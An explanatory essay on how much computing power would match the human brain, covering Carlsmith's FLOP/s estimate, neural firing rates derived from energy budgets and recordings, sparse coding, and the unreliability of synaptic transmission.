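# Noise, redundancy and overhead in neural computation

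## What does it mean to ask how much of the brain's computation is needed?

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how much computing power would be enough to perform the cognitive tasks a human brain performs, such as reading a paper, planning a journey or writing a program. Most estimates multiply the number of connections between brain cells by the number of electrical pulses that reach each connection per second, and then by a number of operations assigned to each pulse. Others start from proteins, energy use or the eye. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. Better measurement would remove only part of this spread. Much of the rest arises because people who give a number for "the brain's computation" are answering different questions.

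### From one spike to the next

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in signalling, and about as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep charged atoms such as sodium and potassium at different concentrations inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in, and the voltage jumps. This jump, called a spike, is a brief, all-or-nothing pulse that travels down the axon to its endings.

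Each ending of the axon meets another cell, usually at a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse, where a very narrow gap separates the two cells. An arriving spike lets calcium into the ending, and the calcium can make a vesicle, a small sac of signalling chemicals (neurotransmitters), fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap. The chance that a spike arriving at a release site makes it release a vesicle is called the release probability. The released neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell and pushes that cell's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists call the average size of this push the synaptic weight.

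A neuron typically has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. Its dendrites carry synaptic inputs towards the cell body, sometimes combining them nonlinearly on the way (dendritic computation), and the cell fires a spike if its voltage crosses the threshold. Learning changes the synaptic weights and other properties of the cells over time. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond or learn. Glia, which are non-neuronal cells, maintain the tissue and in some cases also influence signalling.

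### Carlsmith's estimate

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) draws on this picture and consultations with more than thirty experts to estimate an answer in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of them a computer performs per second. Carlsmith assumes only that a computer with enough arithmetic could perform the same tasks as the brain, which doesn't require neurons to do arithmetic. He also assumes ample memory and fast enough movement of data, so a real machine with the right FLOP/s could still fall short.

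His main method adds three budgets:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling covers the crossing of synapses and the process that determines whether the receiving cell fires. Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second. The simplest treatment of an arrival takes one FLOP, to add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. At the high end he allows 100 FLOPs, which leaves some margin above one published figure of 40 FLOPs for modelling how a synapse's effect rises and decays. The total for synapses is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For firing, he gives each of 10¹¹ neurons between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed a model of the cell one thinks necessary, and gets the same range. He adds at most another 100 FLOPs per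 arriving spike for learning. Neuromodulators, glia and the remaining mechanisms add little in his view, because each is slower than standard signalling, less precisely targeted, no more common or less clearly relevant to the tasks.

Carlsmith's main estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that the tasks require more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent.

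The agreement between the budgets is weaker evidence than it looks. Carlsmith began with one FLOP per arriving spike, noticed how much an extra factor of a hundred would cover, and acknowledges that his low and high figures are neither principled nor fully independent. Most of the older estimates don't provide a separate check either. Ralph Merkle, Carver Mead, Ray Kurzweil, Max Tegmark and others also multiplied the number of synapses by the rate of spikes, so an error in that approach would affect them all. Carlsmith's totals also depend heavily on his choice to count computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would use 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before it included any further biology.

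The most relevant caveat here is that none of his methods finds the minimum computation needed. He compares the task to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists to study. Counting the bricks in the old bridge can show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better engineer would use.

Forecasters of AI progress care about this question because a brain compute estimate is one of their few guides to how much computation human-level performance should take to run and, with further assumptions, to train. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to set the computation for the hardest tasks, then raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Someone who believed that most neural activity was dispensable would lower the estimate instead.

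### Four quantities under one name

At least four things pass for "the brain's computation":

- Physical events are whatever happens in the tissue: spikes, vesicle releases, ions crossing membranes, proteins changing shape.
- Simulation cost is the computation it takes to reproduce a neuron's or circuit's physical behaviour at a chosen level of detail.
- Functional cost is the computation it takes to do the job that the neuron or circuit does for the animal.
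- The least computation for a task is the smallest amount with which any system, however unlike a brain, could perform it.

Simulating a system's parts can take far more computation than doing the system's job. A computer chip is a useful example because engineers know what it does. Carlsmith imagines someone applying Carlsmith's own method to a V100, an older AI chip, without understanding it. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick would give an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip actually delivers about 10¹⁴. Treating the computation needed to simulate the transistors as the computation needed to do the chip's job would therefore produce an overestimate by a factor of 200,000. Hobbyists found a similar gap when they simulated the 6502, an early microprocessor, transistor by transistor. Their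 simulation ran at about a thousand ticks a second on a computer whose own clock ran about a million times faster. Even the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s may be more than a task requires, since the program on the chip may be wasteful.

The brain's simulation cost depends almost entirely on the level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, cite a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for a human brain and say it is unresolved which biological details matter. They call a model an "emulation" if it reproduces a brain's internal causes and a "simulation" if it only matches the brain's outputs, so simulation cost, as defined above, is the cost of what they call emulation. Carlsmith's main method uses one of the four quantities to estimate another. He takes the cost of simulating neurons in a simplified way as an amount that should cover their functional cost.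 This figure is too low if the simplification drops something essential, and too high if it keeps details the task doesn't need.

Estimating how much computation a brain function needs is difficult partly because somebody has to decide what the function is. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the job of the retina, the sheet of neurons at the back of the eye, as detecting edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations a second. Carlsmith roughly estimates that neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if scaled up to the whole organ. Moravec's description is incomplete, since the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light, but an exact copy of its spike trains may well contain more detail than the rest of the brain uses.

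Overhead is neural activity or machinery that a different system could omit and still perform the same cognitive tasks. The standard of comparison is the least computation that could perform those tasks, so even neurons that an animal depends on can count as overhead. Suppose a hundred unreliable neurons carry the same signal so that the cells downstream can average away the errors. An animal that lost most of these neurons would see or move worse, but they are still overhead if a system with reliable parts could carry the signal once. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the tasks the brain's way and 10¹³ FLOP/s would be enough with the best possible method, 99 per cent of the larger figure is overhead.

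Nobody knows the minimum amount of computation needed to do what the brain does. Showing that an amount is enough takes one method that works, while showing that it is required means proving that no more efficient method exists, which is usually far harder. Carlsmith notes this asymmetry throughout his evidence. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's work, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and also occupy most of the brain. If he is right, a system able to do everything a person can do could save less computation, relative to the brain, than a system built for a few skills.

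### The cost of running and the cost of finding

All four quantities concern a system that already works. Finding the algorithm takes research and training, which can require far more computation. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier, ResNet-152, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A proof that human-level thought could run on 10¹³ FLOP/s would therefore be very weak evidence about how soon anyone could build such a system.

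The same brain tissue both learns and performs, which blurs the boundary between the computation needed for each. Carlsmith includes learning in the computation needed to run the brain, on the reasonable ground that picking up a new skill is itself one of the tasks a brain can do. A machine that only had to use skills it already had would not need that part. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggested that the brain may have all its neurons and synapses because they make it more likely to converge on a solution while it learns, and that much less computation might approximate the function it ends up with. If so, most of an adult's neurons would be overhead when performing a learned skill such as tying shoelaces, though possibly not when learning it.

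### Two opposed claims

One camp holds that most of the activity in the usual counts is overhead, partly because neurons are slow and unreliable and many of them appear to carry the same information. Evolution also had to build a brain that fits in a skull, grows from a small genome, runs on little energy and stays alive, without ever being able to restart the design. Computer designers face few of these limits, so much of what the brain does, even internally, may be easy for machines with faster and more reliable parts. Carlsmith leans this way. He finds the reasons to think his range is too high more compelling than the reasons to think it is too low.

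The other camp holds that counting spikes and weights leaves out the more sophisticated computation. Marblestone described how the effect of a single spike might depend on the mix of neuromodulators present, the recent pattern of spikes at that synapse, the concentrations of several ions and the time since a pulse last travelled back from the cell's outer branches. A synapse would then have dozens of internal states, and a single addition would not capture what it does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as a reference unit, holds that including dendrites and then the slower dynamics of neuromodulators and glia raises the estimate by orders of magnitude. Another argument is that neuroscientists have the concept of a synaptic push on the voltage partly because electrodes can measure it, and better tools may reveal logic that nobody has yet looked for.

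Even people who take the second claim seriously put limits on it. Marblestone's best guess was 10 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike. He would have found thousands very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. He also pointed out that complexity adds to the computation required mainly when something must be computed afresh at roughly every spike. For example, a weight that depends on twenty factors but changes over minutes takes little computation to keep up to date.

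The two claims can both be true because they concern different quantities. The claim about missing processing concerns how much computation neurons perform, while the claim about overhead concerns how much of it another system could leave out. For example, dendrites might do a great deal of intricate processing that a better design would not need.

People's answers often depend on where they put the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted started from simple models that had had some success and wanted a reason to add detail, while others started from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and wanted a reason to leave any of it out. Neither group can easily give the other such a reason, because so little is known about what most circuits are for.

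### Why biology alone cannot decide

Showing that a feature matters to a brain doesn't establish that a computer would need it. The pumps that maintain a neuron's voltage are a clear example, because the neuron can't do without them but a computer needs no counterpart. Marblestone distinguished more generally between the FLOP/s that would capture everything a brain does, including keeping its own cells in balance, and the FLOP/s that would capture only what is relevant to computation.

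The crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small circuit that produces rhythmic activity, is a harder case because its complexity could be mistaken for hidden computation. Its neurons contain elaborate molecular machinery, and the activity of their genes varies a lot from one crab to the next. In the account that Marblestone gave Open Philanthropy, the machinery serves mainly to make the circuit robust, by steering each animal's cells to one of the many settings that produce a working rhythm. Standard neuron models describe the rhythm itself very well, so an engineer who wanted only the rhythm could specify it directly and leave out the machinery.

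A low rate of signalling also does not by itself show that little computation goes on inside a neuron. Some experts told Carlsmith that a neuron receives and sends too few bits to be computing anything very complicated, but a short input and a short output can have an enormous calculation between them. Factorisation is one example, though presumably not one that neurons perform. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took the equivalent of about 900 years of work by a single processor core.

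Complete data might not settle the matter either. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

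## How often do neurons fire?

The average firing rate is the least settled input to brain compute estimates that count spikes at synapses. Assumed rates differ by a factor of a thousand, from 0.1 Hz at the low end of Carlsmith's range to 100 Hz in several older estimates, while published synapse counts differ by about a factor of ten.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, a firing rate of 100 Hz and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The engineer Carver Mead had assumed 10 Hz. Replacing Bostrom's 100 Hz with 0.1 to 1 Hz would lower his answer by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

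Neurons can fire at 100 Hz, and some fast-firing cells in human cortex exceed 300 Hz in the laboratory. But the multiplication requires an average rate across all neurons over time, including when they are silent. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* found informal sources that gave figures from under 1 Hz to 200 Hz, without references.

### An estimate from the energy supply

Spikes use energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used this limit to calculate an average firing rate for the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet of about 19 billion neurons. He counted energy in molecules of ATP, which carry energy inside cells.

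1. Brain scans show that the cortex consumes about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. With 30 ATP from each glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, the supply is 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute.
2. Drugs that block the pumps for sodium and potassium cut consumption by about half, so the pumps use about 1.7 × 10²¹.
3. Most of that maintains the resting voltage of neurons and glia, which takes 1.3 × 10²¹ even if no cell fires. About 3.9 × 10²⁰ remains for spikes.
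4. Pumping the ions back after one spike takes about 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP. More than half of this pays for currents at the receiving synapses, and most of the rest for carrying the pulse along some 10 centimetres of axon.
5. Dividing the supply by the cost gives the rate:

3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per neuron per second

The result depends mostly on the third step, because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If the pumps take 40 per cent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the average rate falls to 0.02 Hz, and if they take 60 per cent it rises to 0.30 Hz. Both figures are within the published range. If the resting state used about a third more energy, none would be left for spikes. Lennie wrote that no single uncertainty has a large effect, which is hard to reconcile with the fifteenfold difference this one makes.

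His other tests changed the estimate less. Raising glucose consumption to the highest published value gives 0.51 Hz. Varying the share of spikes that fail at the synapse between 20 and 80 per cent gives 0.12 to 0.24 Hz. He also combined several assumptions that tend to understate the energy spikes use or overstate the energy available: less reliable synapses, thicker but shorter fibres, some insulated axons, more glucose and a larger share of energy for the pumps. That combination gives 0.94 Hz, which is why Carlsmith uses 1 Hz as his upper figure.

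The figure for the energy a human spike uses is itself extrapolated from rodents. *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimated the energy use of rodent neurons. Lennie scaled the estimate up for longer fibres and more synapses, and calculated that a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's. The rodent budget assumed that four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters the axon, but in 2009 Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger measured only about 1.3 times the minimum in axons from the rat hippocampus. If human cortical axons are as efficient, the same arithmetic gives a firing rate of about 0.2 Hz. The change is small because synaptic currents use more energy than the pulse itself.

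Estimates differ more over how much energy goes on signalling. Attwell and Laughlin assigned 47 per cent of the rodent energy budget to spikes and 34 per cent to their effects at receiving synapses, whereas the human calculation assigns only 13 per cent to restoring the ions after spikes. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) attributes the gap to differences between rodent and human brains and to the scaling, but expresses little confidence in the method. It also notes that even if essentially all the energy went on signalling, the estimated average firing rate would rise only about eightfold, to little more than 1 Hz.

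The energy argument is therefore much better at ruling out high average firing rates than at choosing between low ones. At an average of 1.8 Hz, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 Hz it would use more than the whole body. Even on the assumptions that give a low energy use per spike, the cortex would exceed the whole brain's normal consumption at 3.1 Hz. An average of 10 Hz would be possible only if the estimated energy per spike were much too high, and 100 Hz looks impossible.

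These figures cover only the neocortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons. AI Impacts extended them to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, and got 0.29 Hz. After considering other evidence, its best guess was 0.1 to 2 Hz. The extension is crude because the types of neuron differ greatly between regions.

### What electrodes record

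Recordings from single cells usually give higher numbers. One study that AI Impacts cites found averages of 3 to 4 Hz in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats watching natural scenes, and 14 to 18 Hz in awake macaques. However, the study included only cells that responded to visual stimuli, and a short recording session can easily miss a cell that rarely fires.

Shoham and colleagues considered how many cells an electrode should detect, given its position in the tissue, and conservatively estimated that at least 90 per cent are "silent", meaning too quiet to detect, though they may still fire. If an electrode picks up one cell in ten, and those cells average 5 Hz while the rest almost never fire, the true average is about 0.5 Hz. AI Impacts therefore divides many recorded rates by ten. This rough correction is reasonable, but it is too severe for studies that already follow quiet cells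 for hours or days. It also doesn't apply to every cell type, and Shoham and colleagues named inhibitory interneurons and the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum as exceptions.

In long recordings, the average firing rates of individual cortical neurons span at least four orders of magnitude, according to *The log-dynamic brain* (Buzsáki and Mizuseki, 2014), a review of data from rats, mice, monkeys and people. The distribution is roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. This shape arises when many independent factors multiply, just as a bell curve arises when many add.

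In a log-normal population the average is well above the typical cell:

average rate = median rate × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate. If 99 per cent of cells have rates within a range of four orders of magnitude, σ is about 1.8. The average rate is then about five times the median, and the fastest tenth of the cells produce about 70 per cent of the spikes. If a recording includes slightly too many or too few of these fast cells, its average will be badly wrong. Multiplying the average rate by the number of synapses also assumes that fast and slow cells have about the same number of outputs. If fast cells had more, the estimate would be too low.

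The human recordings in the review include 190 principal cells, the main excitatory type, in the temporal lobe during sleep, and 917 cells from several cortical areas during various tasks. Both sets show the same skew. Researchers can now record more than 200 human cortical neurons at once during brain surgery with Neuropixels, silicon probes with many closely spaced contacts. They have sorted the cells into eight classes with different firing rates. Denser sampling reduces the risk of missing quiet cells, but recordings from surgical patients still can't establish an average for the healthy waking brain.

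### Counting by event or by time-step

The table gives the number of synaptic updates per second for the low and high synapse counts. In the first four rows, a program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. In the last row, it updates every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives.

| Method of counting | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spikes at 0.1 Hz | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ |
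| Spikes at 1 Hz | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes at 10 Hz | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ |
| Spikes at 100 Hz | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Every millisecond | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ |

At 0.1 to 1 Hz, a synapse receives one spike every 1,000 to 10,000 milliseconds, so a program that updates it every millisecond does 1,000 to 10,000 updates per spike. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, which AI Impacts lists, comes from a table that calculates the computation needed for simulation using time-steps. Bostrom's earlier figure mixed counting by spikes with counting by time-steps, since he used 100 Hz both as the average firing rate and as a time resolution of 10 milliseconds.

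Counting by event is valid if nothing at the synapse needs computing between spikes. Many slow changes meet this condition. For example, if a quantity decays exponentially, a program can wait until the next spike arrives and then multiply the quantity by e^(−t/τ), where t is the time elapsed and τ is the decay's time constant. The condition fails if a synapse keeps interacting with its surroundings in ways that no such shortcut captures, as might happen in some forms of learning.

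Unlike synapses, neurons may need updating between spike arrivals, because the simulation may have to check a neuron's voltage to determine when it fires. Carlsmith describes one large simulation that updated neurons at every time-step but synapses only when spikes reached them. Updating 10¹¹ neurons every millisecond takes 10¹⁴ updates a second, which equals the number of spike arrivals when 10¹⁴ synapses receive spikes at 1 Hz. Lowering the firing rate below 1 Hz would save little computation unless the program could also update the neurons less often.

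Energy also limits the combinations in the table, because a neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike. The highest synapse count combined with the highest firing rate is therefore less plausible than either figure alone. Lennie's figures imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex, which would receive about 5 × 10¹³ spikes a second at 0.16 Hz.

### Is a silent neuron idle?

If a strong signal is a neuron firing at 50 Hz for a fifth of a second, the energy supply allows only about 1 in 312 cortical neurons to send one at any moment, and only if all the others stay silent. Lennie estimated that even in strongly driven visual cortex, the share is between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25. He took this as support for sparse coding, Horace Barlow's 1961 proposal that the brain represents each thing with a small fraction of its neurons.

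In a sparse code, silent cells carry information too. Suppose exactly 3 of 100 neurons are active. There are 161,700 ways to choose them, so the pattern can carry about 17 bits, or almost 6 per spike if each active cell fires once. With 50 of 100 active, the pattern can carry about 96 bits but fewer than 2 per spike. The sparse pattern is more efficient when spikes use a lot of energy, and it depends on the other 97 cells staying silent. In models that account for the energy used both to fire spikes and to keep cells ready, the most efficient active fraction is between 1 and 4 per cent.

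This doesn't show that every quiet neuron is doing something useful. Buzsáki and Mizuseki considered two explanations for the skew in firing rates. Quiet cells might fire mainly in response to the particular input they represent, in which case different cells should be most active in different situations. Or some cells might simply be more excitable or better connected and fire more in every situation. Over long periods, the evidence favours the second explanation, since a neuron's rate in one maze predicts its rate in another, and its rate in sleep predicts its rate during exploration. *Logarithmic distributions prove that intrinsic learning is Hebbian* similarly reports that slow neurons never reach the rates of fast ones, even when fully activated.

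The shape of the firing-rate distribution can't show whether efficient coding produced it. *An Efficient Coding Hypothesis Links Sparsity and Selectivity of Neural Responses* obtained log-normal rates from a model of efficient coding, but a theoretical study described in *A Markov model for the temporal dynamics of balanced random networks* obtained them from random wiring with no code to optimise.

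Slow-firing neurons may matter most for learning. In the hippocampus, experiments that strengthen or weaken synapses can give a neuron a preferred location or remove it, most readily if the neuron fires slowly. Buzsáki and Mizuseki suggest that a minority of neurons, perhaps a tenth, can handle most situations, but that getting everything right all the time takes a very large fraction of the network. If so, the slow-firing majority is partly a reserve for rare cases and new memories, and a machine without it might do well on ordinary tasks but fail on unusual ones.

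Silent neurons add little to an estimate of the brain's compute. A program could store which 3 of 100 cells are active as an 18-bit number and do no arithmetic for the other 97. It would still need memory for whatever the synapses of those 97 had learned.

### Sparse artificial networks

Many large language models also leave most of their parameters, the numbers they learn in training, unused at any moment. In a mixture-of-experts design, a small router selects a few blocks of the network for each token (a word or piece of a word) and skips the rest. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token, or 3 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, released in February 2026, uses 17 billion of 397 billion, or 4 per cent. At roughly two FLOPs per active parameter, Kimi K2 needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, compared with 2 × 10¹²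 if it used all its parameters.

The percentages resemble those for cortex, but the sparsity is much coarser. A router switches whole blocks of millions of parameters on or off, and every weight in a selected block is used. In cortex, the active cells are scattered among silent ones, and which cells are active changes from moment to moment.

Designers choose large blocks because graphics processors reach their advertised speeds by multiplying dense grids of numbers. The chip fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for many inputs. When activity is scattered, the program must first find the active units, then fetch weights from irregular places in memory and use each perhaps once. Filling the gaps with zeros restores the regular grid but wastes most of the multiplications. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, which some newer chips address by skipping the zeros.

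Slow memory can hold a chip far below its rated speed. A chip that can perform 10¹⁴ operations a second but reads 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory can fetch at most 10¹² one-byte weights a second. If it used each weight once, it would run at about 1 per cent of its rated speed. Handling 10¹⁴ synaptic arrivals a second in this way would take about a hundred such chips, although one chip's rated speed is enough for the arithmetic.

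## Why do synapses fail to pass on so many spikes?

Many of the spikes that reach a synapse never affect the next cell. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020) write in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* that spikes usually fail to release neurotransmitter. An estimate of the brain's compute that counts operations for every arriving spike could therefore be several times too high, or too low if a computer would have to imitate the randomness.

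### How a synapse releases a vesicle

A few vesicles are usually already docked at the active zone, the patch of the axon ending's membrane where vesicles fuse. A spike lets in calcium, which can trigger fusion by binding to sensor proteins on these vesicles. At most excitatory synapses in the cortex, the neurotransmitter is glutamate, which acts mainly on AMPA receptors, channels that let current into the receiving cell.

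Vesicle fusion is random, so the same spike may release a vesicle on one occasion and nothing on the next. A release site also takes time to refill after it empties. In *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off*, Mahajan and Nadkarni (2020) assume an average refill time of two seconds per vesicle in a model based on recordings from rats.

Neuroscientists usually describe release with a binomial model, which José del Castillo and Bernard Katz introduced in 1954. It treats a connection as N independent release sites. Each site releases a vesicle with probability p when a spike arrives, and each vesicle produces a response of size q. The response then has

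mean = Npq

variance = Np(1 − p)q²

and the chance that at least one site releases a vesicle is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each site has a 0.2 probability of releasing a vesicle, a single site does so on 20 per cent of spikes, while at least one of six sites does so on 74 per cent. The response also varies less relative to its mean, with a standard deviation of twice the mean for one site and 0.8 times the mean for six. Six sites use more vesicles, an average of 1.2 per spike compared with 0.2 for one.

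Experimenters can't usually see the sites, so they infer N, p and q from the responses. They raise or lower the calcium around the cells, which changes p, and record the mean and variance of the responses at each level. In the binomial model, the variance equals q × mean − mean²/N, so when variance is plotted against mean, the initial slope gives q and the curvature gives N. Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton (2026), in *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity*, note that real synapses break the model's assumptions. For example, sites differ from one another, and their responses don't simply add up. The estimates are still useful, but N is the number of sites that would explain the data, which may not be a number of physical objects.

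### How reliable are synapses?

Synapses of the same type can differ greatly in how reliably they respond to spikes. In the recordings that Mahajan and Nadkarni used, from a pathway in the rat hippocampus, the chance that a synapse responded to an isolated spike ranged from about 5 to almost 100 per cent. The chance of a response also depended on recent activity. Their fitted formula implies that a synapse which responds to 10 per cent of isolated spikes responds to about 29 per cent of those that arrive 40 milliseconds after another spike, and so passes on bursts better than single spikes.

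A low release probability at each site doesn't necessarily make a connection unreliable, because the connection may have several sites. BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, gives a release probability per site of about 0.7 for connections with a single site, 0.25 to 0.4 for those with four and 0.1 for those with about ten. With these figures, the chance that a connection releases at least one vesicle is between 65 and 87 per cent in every case.

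These measurements come largely from slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish, where synapses seem to be more reliable than in a living animal. *The low synaptic release probability in vivo* (Borst, 2010) reports that an active zone's average chance of releasing at least one vesicle may be as high as 50 per cent in slices and cultured cells. The evidence that it is much lower in the living brain is indirect. If a spike used up a large share of the docked vesicles, the next response would usually be smaller. In living animals, response size depends little on recent spikes, which suggests that each spike uses few vesicles. *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles* gives a typical success rate of about 15 per cent, and *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* says it may be as low as 10 per cent in living animals. Both cite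 Borst, so they add little independent evidence.

Borst suggests four reasons for the difference. Slices often come from younger animals, their neurons are less active beforehand, the fluid around them contains more calcium, and they have less background neurotransmitter to suppress release. Calcium alone could have a large effect. In *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*, De Kock and Feldmeyer (2023) found that most experiments on connections between cortical neurons use 2 millimolar calcium, whereas the fluid around the human brain can contain as little as 1.2. At one type of connection in rats, transmission failed on 27 per cent of spikes at 2 millimolar and 63 per cent at 1 millimolar.

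### A more reliable human connection

Those rat figures come from *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release* (Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues, 2016), which compared the same type of connection in rats and people. The connection runs from pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, to fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit their neighbours. Both types of cell were in layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex. The human samples were tissue that surgeons had to remove to reach deep tumours.

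| | Human | Rat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release sites per connection | 20.5 | 4.7 |
| Contacts per connection | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Release sites per active zone | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Docked vesicles per active zone | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Release probability at 1.5 millimolar calcium | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Failures at 1.5 millimolar calcium | 2% | 39% |

The binomial model reproduces the rat failure rate well, since 4.7 sites with a release probability of 0.17 would all fail to release on 42 per cent of spikes. It predicts almost no failures for the average human connection. The measured human failure rate of 2 per cent probably reflects variation between connections, because the weakest had only about five sites.

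The difference between the species looks real, since electron microscope images of docked vesicles also show it. The figure of 6.2 sites per active zone is less certain, because Molnár and colleagues divided the average number of sites by the average number of contacts, using partly different sets of cells. They measured both in only four human connections, where the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 13.3, and in one rat connection.

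These synapses are also unusually strong. According to *Human-Specific Cortical Synaptic Connections and Their Plasticity*, a single spike in a human pyramidal cell can make this type of interneuron fire, which researchers had not seen in other species. The figure of six sites can't be generalized to all human synapses. Connections between pyramidal cells are more representative of the cortex, and it is less clear that these are stronger in humans. De Kock and Feldmeyer found a median response of 0.48 millivolts in human studies and 0.43 in mouse studies, but the studies used different calcium concentrations and temperatures. Two research groups that compared the species directly found stronger connections in humans. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) also describes human connections between pyramidal cells as reliable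 and quick to recover after repeated spikes.

Rodent synapses also vary in design. *Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites* (Karlocai, Heredi and colleagues, 2021) reports 1 to 17 sites per active zone, averaging 4.9, in the mouse hippocampus, at connections between the same two broad types of cell that Molnár and colleagues had studied in the cortex. *Estimating the Readily-Releasable Vesicle Pool Size at Synaptic Connections in the Neocortex* (Barros-Zulaica, Rahmon and colleagues, 2019) estimates two to three at connections between large pyramidal cells deep in the rat cortex. Synapses differ between brain areas even within one species and layer. *Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure Using Paired Recordings* reports that connections between excitatory cells in layer 4 of the mouse cortex release at most one vesicle per contact in the visual area but several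 in the area for touch. Assigning a single rodent failure rate to all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ human synapses is therefore hard to justify.

### Can failures save energy?

Each vesicle released makes the receiving cell use energy to pump out the ions that flow in. Failures save some of this energy, but they also lose information. To compare the two, divide time into short bins and let s be the chance that a spike arrives in a bin. If the bins are independent and a site never releases a vesicle without a spike, the releases from one site carry

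I = H(sp) − sH(p)

bits of information per bin about the arriving spikes. Here H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty about an event with probability x. H(sp) is the total uncertainty about whether a release will happen, and sH(p) is the part that comes only from random failures.

At a firing rate of 4 Hz, s = 0.01 in bins of 2.5 milliseconds. A perfectly reliable site (p = 1) transmits H(0.01), or about 0.081 bits per bin. Lowering p to 0.25 reduces this to 0.025 − 0.008, or about 0.017 bits. BioNumbers' *Information speed arriving at- and transmitted from- synapse* gives the same result per second, with 32 bits arriving and 6.8 transmitted.

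In this calculation, failures make the synapse less energy-efficient. The site releases a quarter as many vesicles but transmits only about a fifth as much information, so the information per vesicle falls from 8.1 bits to 6.8. The axon still uses the same energy on each spike. *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) found that information per vesicle can rise with the failure rate in some model synapses, but this requires something that the formula leaves out, such as spikes that carry some of the same information.

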